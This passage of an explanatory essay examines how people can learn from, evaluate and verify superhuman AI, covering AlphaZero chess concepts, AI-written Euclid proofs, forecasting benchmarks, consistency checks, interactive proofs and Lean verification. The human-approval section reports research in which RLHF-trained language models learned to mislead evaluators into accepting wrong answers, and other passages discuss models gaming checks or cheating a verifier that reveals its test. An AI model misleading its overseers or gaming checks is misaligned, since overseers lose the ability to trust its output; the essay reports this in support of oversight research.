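- **n** is the number of clauses in the rule;
- **m** is the number of templates for a clause;
- **p** is the number of basic ideas, such as "move" and "number of pairs";
- **j** is the largest number of conditions in a clause.

In the Island Game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra clause multiplied the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand possible rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses, and there are about 34 billion possible rules of that length.

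The researchers estimated people's limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for a small group of students. They based these estimates on what participants wrote about their strategies in the same experiment, so the theory needs a test on new games. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the explanations had no consistent effect.

If people can take in only so much at once, teachers should break long rules into parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a method of putting a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter ordered lists. Novices did better when they learned to merge before they learned to sort, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Those who also saw machine-made explanations improved their performance by adapting their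 strategies. So people may eventually learn more than they can take in at once.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Those experiments used novices and rules that people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach the world's best chess players something new. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games.

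AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a set of weights, v, on those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and looked for a v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's list of numbers for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ is the list for the matching position in the worse one. In other words, the preferred line has more of the concept throughout. (They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.) Many sets of weights would do, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

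This produced many candidates, some of them useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A teachable concept had to improve its play more than training on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
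- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

The novelty test relies on how AlphaZero's network represents human games. Passing the test is reasonable evidence that a concept is rare in human play, but someone may still have thought of it.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanations and did not know which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

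| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the king's defences, so the extra bishop move was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn's advance.

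Four people are enough to cast doubt on the claim that nobody can learn such ideas, but too few to show how well people learn them in general. The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, though they think players this good already look for strange moves. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test these explanations, and the researchers did make that comparison with a computer as the student.

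The researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any person saw them, so the results don't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They described the remaining concepts as well as they could, but admitted that it was not clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on that concept. If he learned it, he seems to have done so by seeing examples, much as people learn faces.

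### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from human ones

Some mathematicians complain that AI-written proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details, even though a proof gives reasons for its conclusion. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern behind these complaints. They had three language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, using only what came earlier in the book. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each.

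The researchers compared the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions that each proof cited with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. They measured the overlap between two proofs as

overlap = number of items both proofs cite ÷ number of items either proof cites

The overlap averaged 0.68 between two runs of Opus but 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Opus's proofs averaged 568 words, and the human proofs averaged 314. GPT-6 Astra's proofs averaged 375 words but cited even more.

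Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". For one proposition about ratios, Euclid assumes the result is false and derives a contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios and checks it directly, so the two proofs share no citations. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

Part of the gap exists because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves an obvious axiom unstated. But when the researchers counted only citations of earlier theorems, the AI proofs still relied on those from further back in the book.

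These proofs don't seem to rely on concepts that people lack. Where Opus took a different route from Euclid, about half of its extra citations were to things that Euclid's proof depended on indirectly. Readers are more likely to struggle with length, since a named theorem works like the "pair" in noughts and crosses and saves them from going through its proof again. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't test whether anybody found the proofs harder to follow. Research mathematics may also be different, because the models had almost certainly seen Euclid's proofs in training.

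### Whether AI explains better than people do

AI might make up for some of these problems if it could explain things better than people can. The tutoring and law-school studies by Cho, Cohen and their colleagues were somewhat encouraging, but a larger trial was disappointing. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible locations in half. With eight locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that singles out one location gives only 0.54 bits on average.

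A program learned this strategy, and language models explained it in plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short ones by a human expert, and 40 had only the practice problems and feedback. Then everyone solved new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these problems.

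Three language models, including the two that wrote these explanations, had rated this kind of AI-written explanation above the hand-made ones from earlier experiments. For one task, some of the highly rated explanations made the critical mistake of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to remove them. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the expert's short explanations helped with circuits, but the AI's longer ones did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weak evidence for short explanations, though it is better evidence against letting AI judge how well AI teaches.

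The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may well do better. *AI Finds A Way* reports that models can now justify their game moves in English. If those justifications are faithful, they would be a big improvement on showing a grandmaster the solution without an explanation.

An AI can also adapt its explanations to each reader, which a textbook can't do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends this, since an explanation that suits a mathematician may not suit a biologist. Yampolskiy warns that an AI that can predict what a person will understand may also be able to predict what that person will believe. Michie's ultra-strong standard gives some protection, because a merely persuasive explanation should not help anyone solve new problems alone. But meeting the standard doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an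 AI could teach a good method that it did not use itself.

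## What "superhuman" means when nobody knows the right answer

A machine can be better than people at a task even if it can't teach them its method, but somebody still has to establish that it is better. Calling a machine "superhuman" means that it beats a particular group of people at a particular task by a particular measure. A true claim can become false if any of these changes. Chess programs are superhuman at winning games, for example, but their evaluation of a particular position may still be wrong.

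### A task, a comparison group and a measure

A system that beats the median expert may be well worth consulting even if it isn't superhuman. A team of the best people with good tools is harder to beat than the best person alone.

A test of easy questions shows how much the comparison group matters. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For 136 of the questions, four people also attempted each one with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. A single person got 90.8% right on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of the full set right on a single try, so it did better than an ordinary person working alone. But a vote among the four people would necessarily have got every answer right, because the researchers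 kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved.

The measure matters even more. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four that differed only in details such as names or layout, and ran each model six times on every question. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If c of the six attempts at a question were right, the chance that four attempts picked from those six were all right is

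C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This equals 1 if all six attempts were right, but only 5/15, or a third, if five were. The score for the group is the product of the figures for its four questions, so one slip in 24 attempts cuts it from 1 to a third.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this strict measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, which is 29.4 percentage points lower, though the gap was only 6.6 points on a single try. When one right answer in 16 attempts at a group was enough, all 18 models scored above 98%.

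Which of these numbers to use depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. A mathematician who can check proofs could run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, so the model's peak performance matters. Without a way to check proofs, the mathematician can't tell the one success from the 99 failures and needs a model that is right nearly every time.

Nobody gave people the strict test, so these results don't show that models are less dependable than people. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

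### Outcomes and contests

When nobody knows the right answer, the best substitute is to wait for it. Forecasters do this routinely. The forecasting site Metaculus runs seasons in which AI "bots" and professional human forecasters answer the same questions about coming events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the top ten bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

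| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation from one question to the next. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. Any claim that either team is ahead therefore needs other evidence, though this result doesn't prove that they were equally good.

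The result for the same season also depends on the comparison group. The best bots together roughly matched a team of professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, four professionals came ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

A contest can show who is better even when nobody ever learns the ideal answer. In most chess positions nobody knows the best move, but everyone can see who won the game. But winning shows only that the winner did better than the other entrants under that contest's rules. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the 2026 Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, a bot was in first place on August 20 and AI held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written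 a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and had changed his mind.

A dispute over another forecasting test, ForecastBench, is mostly about the human forecasts used for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. It cited earlier trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute had itself warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts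 grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters.

The measure is also open to question because some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment pointed out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that by August 11 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Those 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast. A system could therefore come close to the best people on these questions by copying the market price, but it couldn't do that on questions that no market covers.

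### Comparison with experts

Many results can't be checked against a later outcome, so experts may have to judge them. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) is a careful example. Its organisers collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, so the AI systems could not have read the solutions. Each of five systems got one attempt at each problem. About 30 expert referees reviewed the answers double blind and scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, which makes a bad argument less likely to gain marks for being well written.

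Mathematics suits this method because a referee can follow a proof that they would never have found. But people had already solved all ten problems, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could solve problems that the best mathematicians cannot. It might show that the system was faster than any one of them or could solve a wider range of problems.

Comparing a machine with experts works much less well when the experts' own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose that experts are right on 90% of some yes-or-no questions and a machine is right on 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 85.5% of the questions and both wrong on 0.5%, so they will agree on 86%, and that is the machine's score. A machine that simply copied the experts would be right on only 90% of the questions but would score 100%.

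This could easily have happened with the chess puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave to grandmasters. If the answer key had been the bishop move that seemed natural to the grandmaster, AlphaZero's stranger move would have counted as a mistake. When experts and a stronger machine disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Consistency checks

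People can also look for contradictions among a machine's answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, so people can tell before the event that at least one is wrong.

The forecaster could also improve without learning anything about the world, by lowering both numbers by five points to 55% and 45%. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, counting 1 for something that happened and 0 for something that didn't. Lower scores are better:

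| | Forecasts of 60% and 50% | Forecasts of 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| The event does not happen | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The revised forecasts do slightly better whatever happens.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers, and then test whether the model's answers obey it:

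P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are the questions and f(x) is the model's answer to x. In the forecasting example, P is "the second question is the opposite of the first" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to 1". People only need to understand the rule, which can be simple even if the questions are extremely hard.

They applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and checked its ratings against four rules. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the rating. Playing the move Leela recommends should not change it either, apart from small differences as the game gets closer to its end. The rating should also stay the same if the two sides swap positions. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.

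| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

These mistakes are very rare but serious, since a change of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner could see that the two ratings conflict.

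Leela is still superhuman, since it wins games despite these lapses. But the checks show that a superhuman system's individual judgements are not always better than a person's. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for bad cases instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many of the largest failures. A low failure rate on ordinary positions therefore gives little assurance against someone trying to exploit the system.

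Consistency checks can show that a system is wrong somewhere, but passing them would not prove that it is accurate. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four. A weather forecaster who gave a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain before every dry day would pass the check on opposites. The easy questions from Kelly and colleagues suggest that consistent errors are common. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

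Agreement between different models is not a safe check either, because models can share a weakness. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but nearly always got the other three right.

A developer could also train a model to pass the checks, which might make passing them less informative. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild form of this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to write the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% of questions to 2.9%, but large differences between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This was a small experiment on an old model, and better training might do more. The result still suggests that testers should keep some of their checks secret.

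### Human approval

The weakest evidence that a system is superhuman is that people like its answers. Approval is still some evidence, because people can often judge things they can't do. For example, someone whose reactions are too slow to play a video game well can still see which of two players' spaceships blew up.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play nine video games without giving them the games' rewards. The programs learned from recordings of human play and from comparisons in which a judge picked the better of two short clips. A separate network learned to predict the judge's choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The programs reached superhuman scores in two games.

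In most of these runs, the "judge" was software that picked the clip with the higher true score. The study therefore mainly shows that accurate comparisons are enough to train a superhuman player, even when nobody demonstrates superhuman play. Whether people can make accurate comparisons depends on the task, but it's fairly easy when mistakes are visible on the screen.

Many mistakes are not visible to the people checking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The tasks were answering questions about a long passage and writing computer programs. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading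 questions and 18 on the programs.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but training favoured answers that looked right, whether or not they were correct. The models in this study are now very old, and people with more time would have caught more mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But approval clearly rose while correctness stayed the same. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers. Without them, the rise in approval would have looked like progress.

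### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Suppose a system beats the best people at nearly everything they can check. Concluding that it is probably also better at the things they can't check requires the rarely stated assumption that how well the system does a task has nothing to do with whether people can check it.

The premise has some merit. Whether a question can be checked sometimes has little to do with the skill needed to answer it. A good forecaster would use much the same knowledge of politics to answer "Will the minister resign this year?", which can be checked by January, and "Would the minister have resigned if the newspapers had never found the letter?", which can never be checked. People also reason this way about each other, as when a patient trusts a doctor because of the doctor's good record, even though nobody will follow up on the outcome of the patient's own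 case.

Language models have also tended to improve at different tasks around the same time. De Neufville doubted that they could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but dropped that view partly because they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. By then they had also become much better at forecasting. If one general ability explains both improvements, it would be surprising if it stopped working exactly where people can no longer check the answers.

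The main argument against the premise follows from Wei's point that checks help create the skill. If he is right, the tasks people can check are a biased sample, because training has worked best on them. On other tasks, training has to rely on approval or a weaker supervisor's judgement, and it may produce a different kind of skill, as it did for Wen and colleagues.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this bias is already visible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they write of "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

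This is evidence against the premise, but it has limits. The reviewers could tell that the papers were bad, so the work could be checked, though slowly. The agents may also have failed because open-ended projects are long and messy. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If later papers pass review, the gap will have narrowed for work that experts can judge, but we still won't know whether it has narrowed for work they can't.

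The easy questions provide another reason for caution, because people and models found different things difficult. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People's intuition about how far a track record extends to new tasks comes from experience with other people. It's safe to assume that a person who is brilliant at logic can count the keys on a ring, but the same assumption about a model would often have been wrong.

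A system's record on checkable tasks is decent evidence of how well it does an uncheckable task when the two differ only in whether the answer ever becomes known, as with the two questions about the minister. The record is much weaker evidence when the system had to learn the uncheckable task from people's approval. In that case, calling the system superhuman is a guess, because nobody has a way to measure how well it does the task.

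We may be able to find out how quickly the evidence weakens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and proposes studying how this success decays on less traditional ones. One example is a conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because only one party will win. But a forecaster can also give the chance of a crash if the Democrats win and the chance if they lose, and one of those two forecasts can be checked after the election. If AI forecasters still beat people on the checkable forecasts across hundreds of such questions, there would be more reason to trust their forecasts that nobody can check.

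## Checking a result that nobody understands

People rely on a system's track record when they can't check its answer. If they can check the answer, they don't need to know how the system found it or how often it has been right before. A child can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved. In November 2026, mathematicians checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, before anybody had understood the proof.

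### What P and NP say about checking

The P versus NP question is about how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check that quickly. For sudoku grids of any size, "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid is the evidence.

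Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the evidence. Nobody knows whether NP contains anything more, but most computer scientists believe it does.

A mathematical proof can be easier to check than to find. Suppose someone asks whether a statement has a proof of at most a million lines, with every step spelled out. A program can check a proposed proof line by line. But there are astronomically many possible proofs, and nobody knows a quick method that always finds a correct one if one exists.

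Problems in NP are guaranteed to have easily checked evidence only when the answer is "yes". If a large sudoku has no solution, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, a delivery company can easily check that a proposed route is shorter than 500 kilometres, but showing that no shorter route exists means ruling out every other route. An AI's claim to have found a plan within budget is therefore much easier to check than a claim to have found the best plan.

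### A test that avoids redoing the work

Checking can also be cheaper for problems that computers already solve quickly. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is a routine step in engineering and in AI itself. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. To get the top-left entry of the product AB, we multiply the first row of A by the first column of B: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose an AI system instead gives C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], which is wrong in one entry.

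The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a way to catch such errors in 1977. The checker picks a random list x of 0s and 1s, then compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is right, the two always agree, because A(Bx) is the same as (AB)x. With the wrong C, the result depends on x:

| x | A(Bx) | Cx | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
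| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test misses an error at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column k, and every number in x is fixed except the kth. Switching the kth number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Bx) and Cx, in the row of the wrong entry, by the size of the error. That difference can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the error. Five tests with fresh random lists therefore miss an error at most 1 time in 32, and twenty tests miss it less than once in a million.

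Each test takes about n² steps for matrices with n rows and n columns, because it only multiplies a matrix by a list. The textbook way of multiplying the matrices themselves takes about n³ steps, because the product has n² entries and each one needs about n multiplications. When n is 10,000, the textbook method takes thousands of times as much work as one test. Faster methods exist, but all the known ones take more than n² steps, so for large matrices checking a product takes less work than computing it, if a tiny chance of error is acceptable.

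The checker learns nothing about how the AI got C. The check works even if the AI is trying to cheat, as long as the AI has to commit to C before the checker picks x. If the AI knew that x would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

### Checks by people who make mistakes

Freivalds' test assumes that whoever runs it gets the arithmetic right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. They model a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim and checks its answers, and they use three numbers:

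- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, which is 1/2 for Freivalds' test;
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly;
- **a** is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an answer good enough to pass a correct check.

A false claim can pass because the check happened to miss the error or because the person slipped. If every slip lets the claim through, which is the worst case, it passes with probability

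1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose that a person carries out Freivalds' test correctly 98% of the time, that the model always answers properly, and that a single failed check means rejection. The 98% is only for illustration:

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 67% |

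More checking isn't always better. Going from five checks to twenty almost rules out accepting a false claim, but the reviewer may reject a third of the true ones. A sensible reviewer would repeat a failed check before rejecting a claim, which would prevent many true claims from being rejected. The theorems in the paper don't cover this procedure, because they assume that the first failure ends the review.

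The paper's soundness theorem gives the reviewer a rule for when to stop checking. The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by 1 − c(1 − q) after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ (delta) is the highest chance they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. However the model adapts its answers to the questions, the chance that the reviewer ever accepts a false claim is at most δ. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with $1 and only plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. With a tolerance of 5% and the figures above, the reviewer needs five passed checks.

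The completeness theorem covers true claims. If the reviewer needs K passed checks and has time for all of them, they accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least

(a × c)^K

when a and c are the same for every check. Soundness doesn't require the model to be honest, but completeness does, since a model that refuses to give usable answers can make any true claim fail.

These theorems only help if q is low enough, and for many claims it isn't. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of finding it. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them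 all would be close to zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much better.

Freivalds' test is efficient because a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible tests fail. A long written argument with one bad step is more like the schedule, where a random check could easily miss the conflict. The idea behind debate is that a rival AI system that knew where the error was could point to it, and the reviewer would then need only one check.

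Zhang and colleagues tested only AI models, which questioned each other without a prescribed check. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions. It accepted 67% of the answers that were initially right and 15% of those that were wrong. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Both models are old now, and a stronger questioner did better on the same exam. But a reviewer can't tell from a satisfying exchange whether the questions would have exposed an error.

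### Formal proofs and Lean

Mathematicians can avoid most human slips by writing a proof that a program can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in principle do this by hand, but in practice there are too many steps, so they use a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

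A Lean user, who may be a person or an AI, states a theorem and then writes a proof. Parts of the software help fill in details, but nobody has to trust them, because a program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Users can also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a library with hundreds of contributors, instead of proving them again.

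Until recently, writing formal proofs was too much work for most purposes. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human labour and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The AI had an existing human proof to follow.

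### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all lie on a single line, the complex numbers with real part 1/2. It implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

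On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalised version of it, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who read 100 pages a day would need nearly seven years to read them.

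Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging such code, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It consists of four questions:

1. Does the statement in the code mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after Alpöge's release, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, answered yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

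### Whether the statement is right

Only people can answer Buzzard's question about meaning, because Lean has no access to what anybody meant. Xena's example, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers.

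Lean accepts this as a *statement*, but it has no proof, so the mistake would come to light when somebody tried to prove it. An AI could also disprove it in one line and appear to have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that for every n of at least 3 *there are* positive a, b and c for which aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. That is true, because a, b and c can all be 1, and 1 + 1 is not 1. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would think that the code had settled a problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

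The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. The proof used Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition of the zeta function is also in Mathlib. So a few people could read everything the claim depended on, even though nobody could read the proof.

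Other statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra, and the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in the list of groups would probably make the statement false, and therefore impossible to prove. But a successful proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

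Sometimes the code is not about the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or about 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, so this was not a deception, but a casual reader would have assumed that it did.

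### Whether the code proves the statement

Compiling the code means having Lean process all of it and report any errors, which is difficult when the code is this long. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same result. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error.

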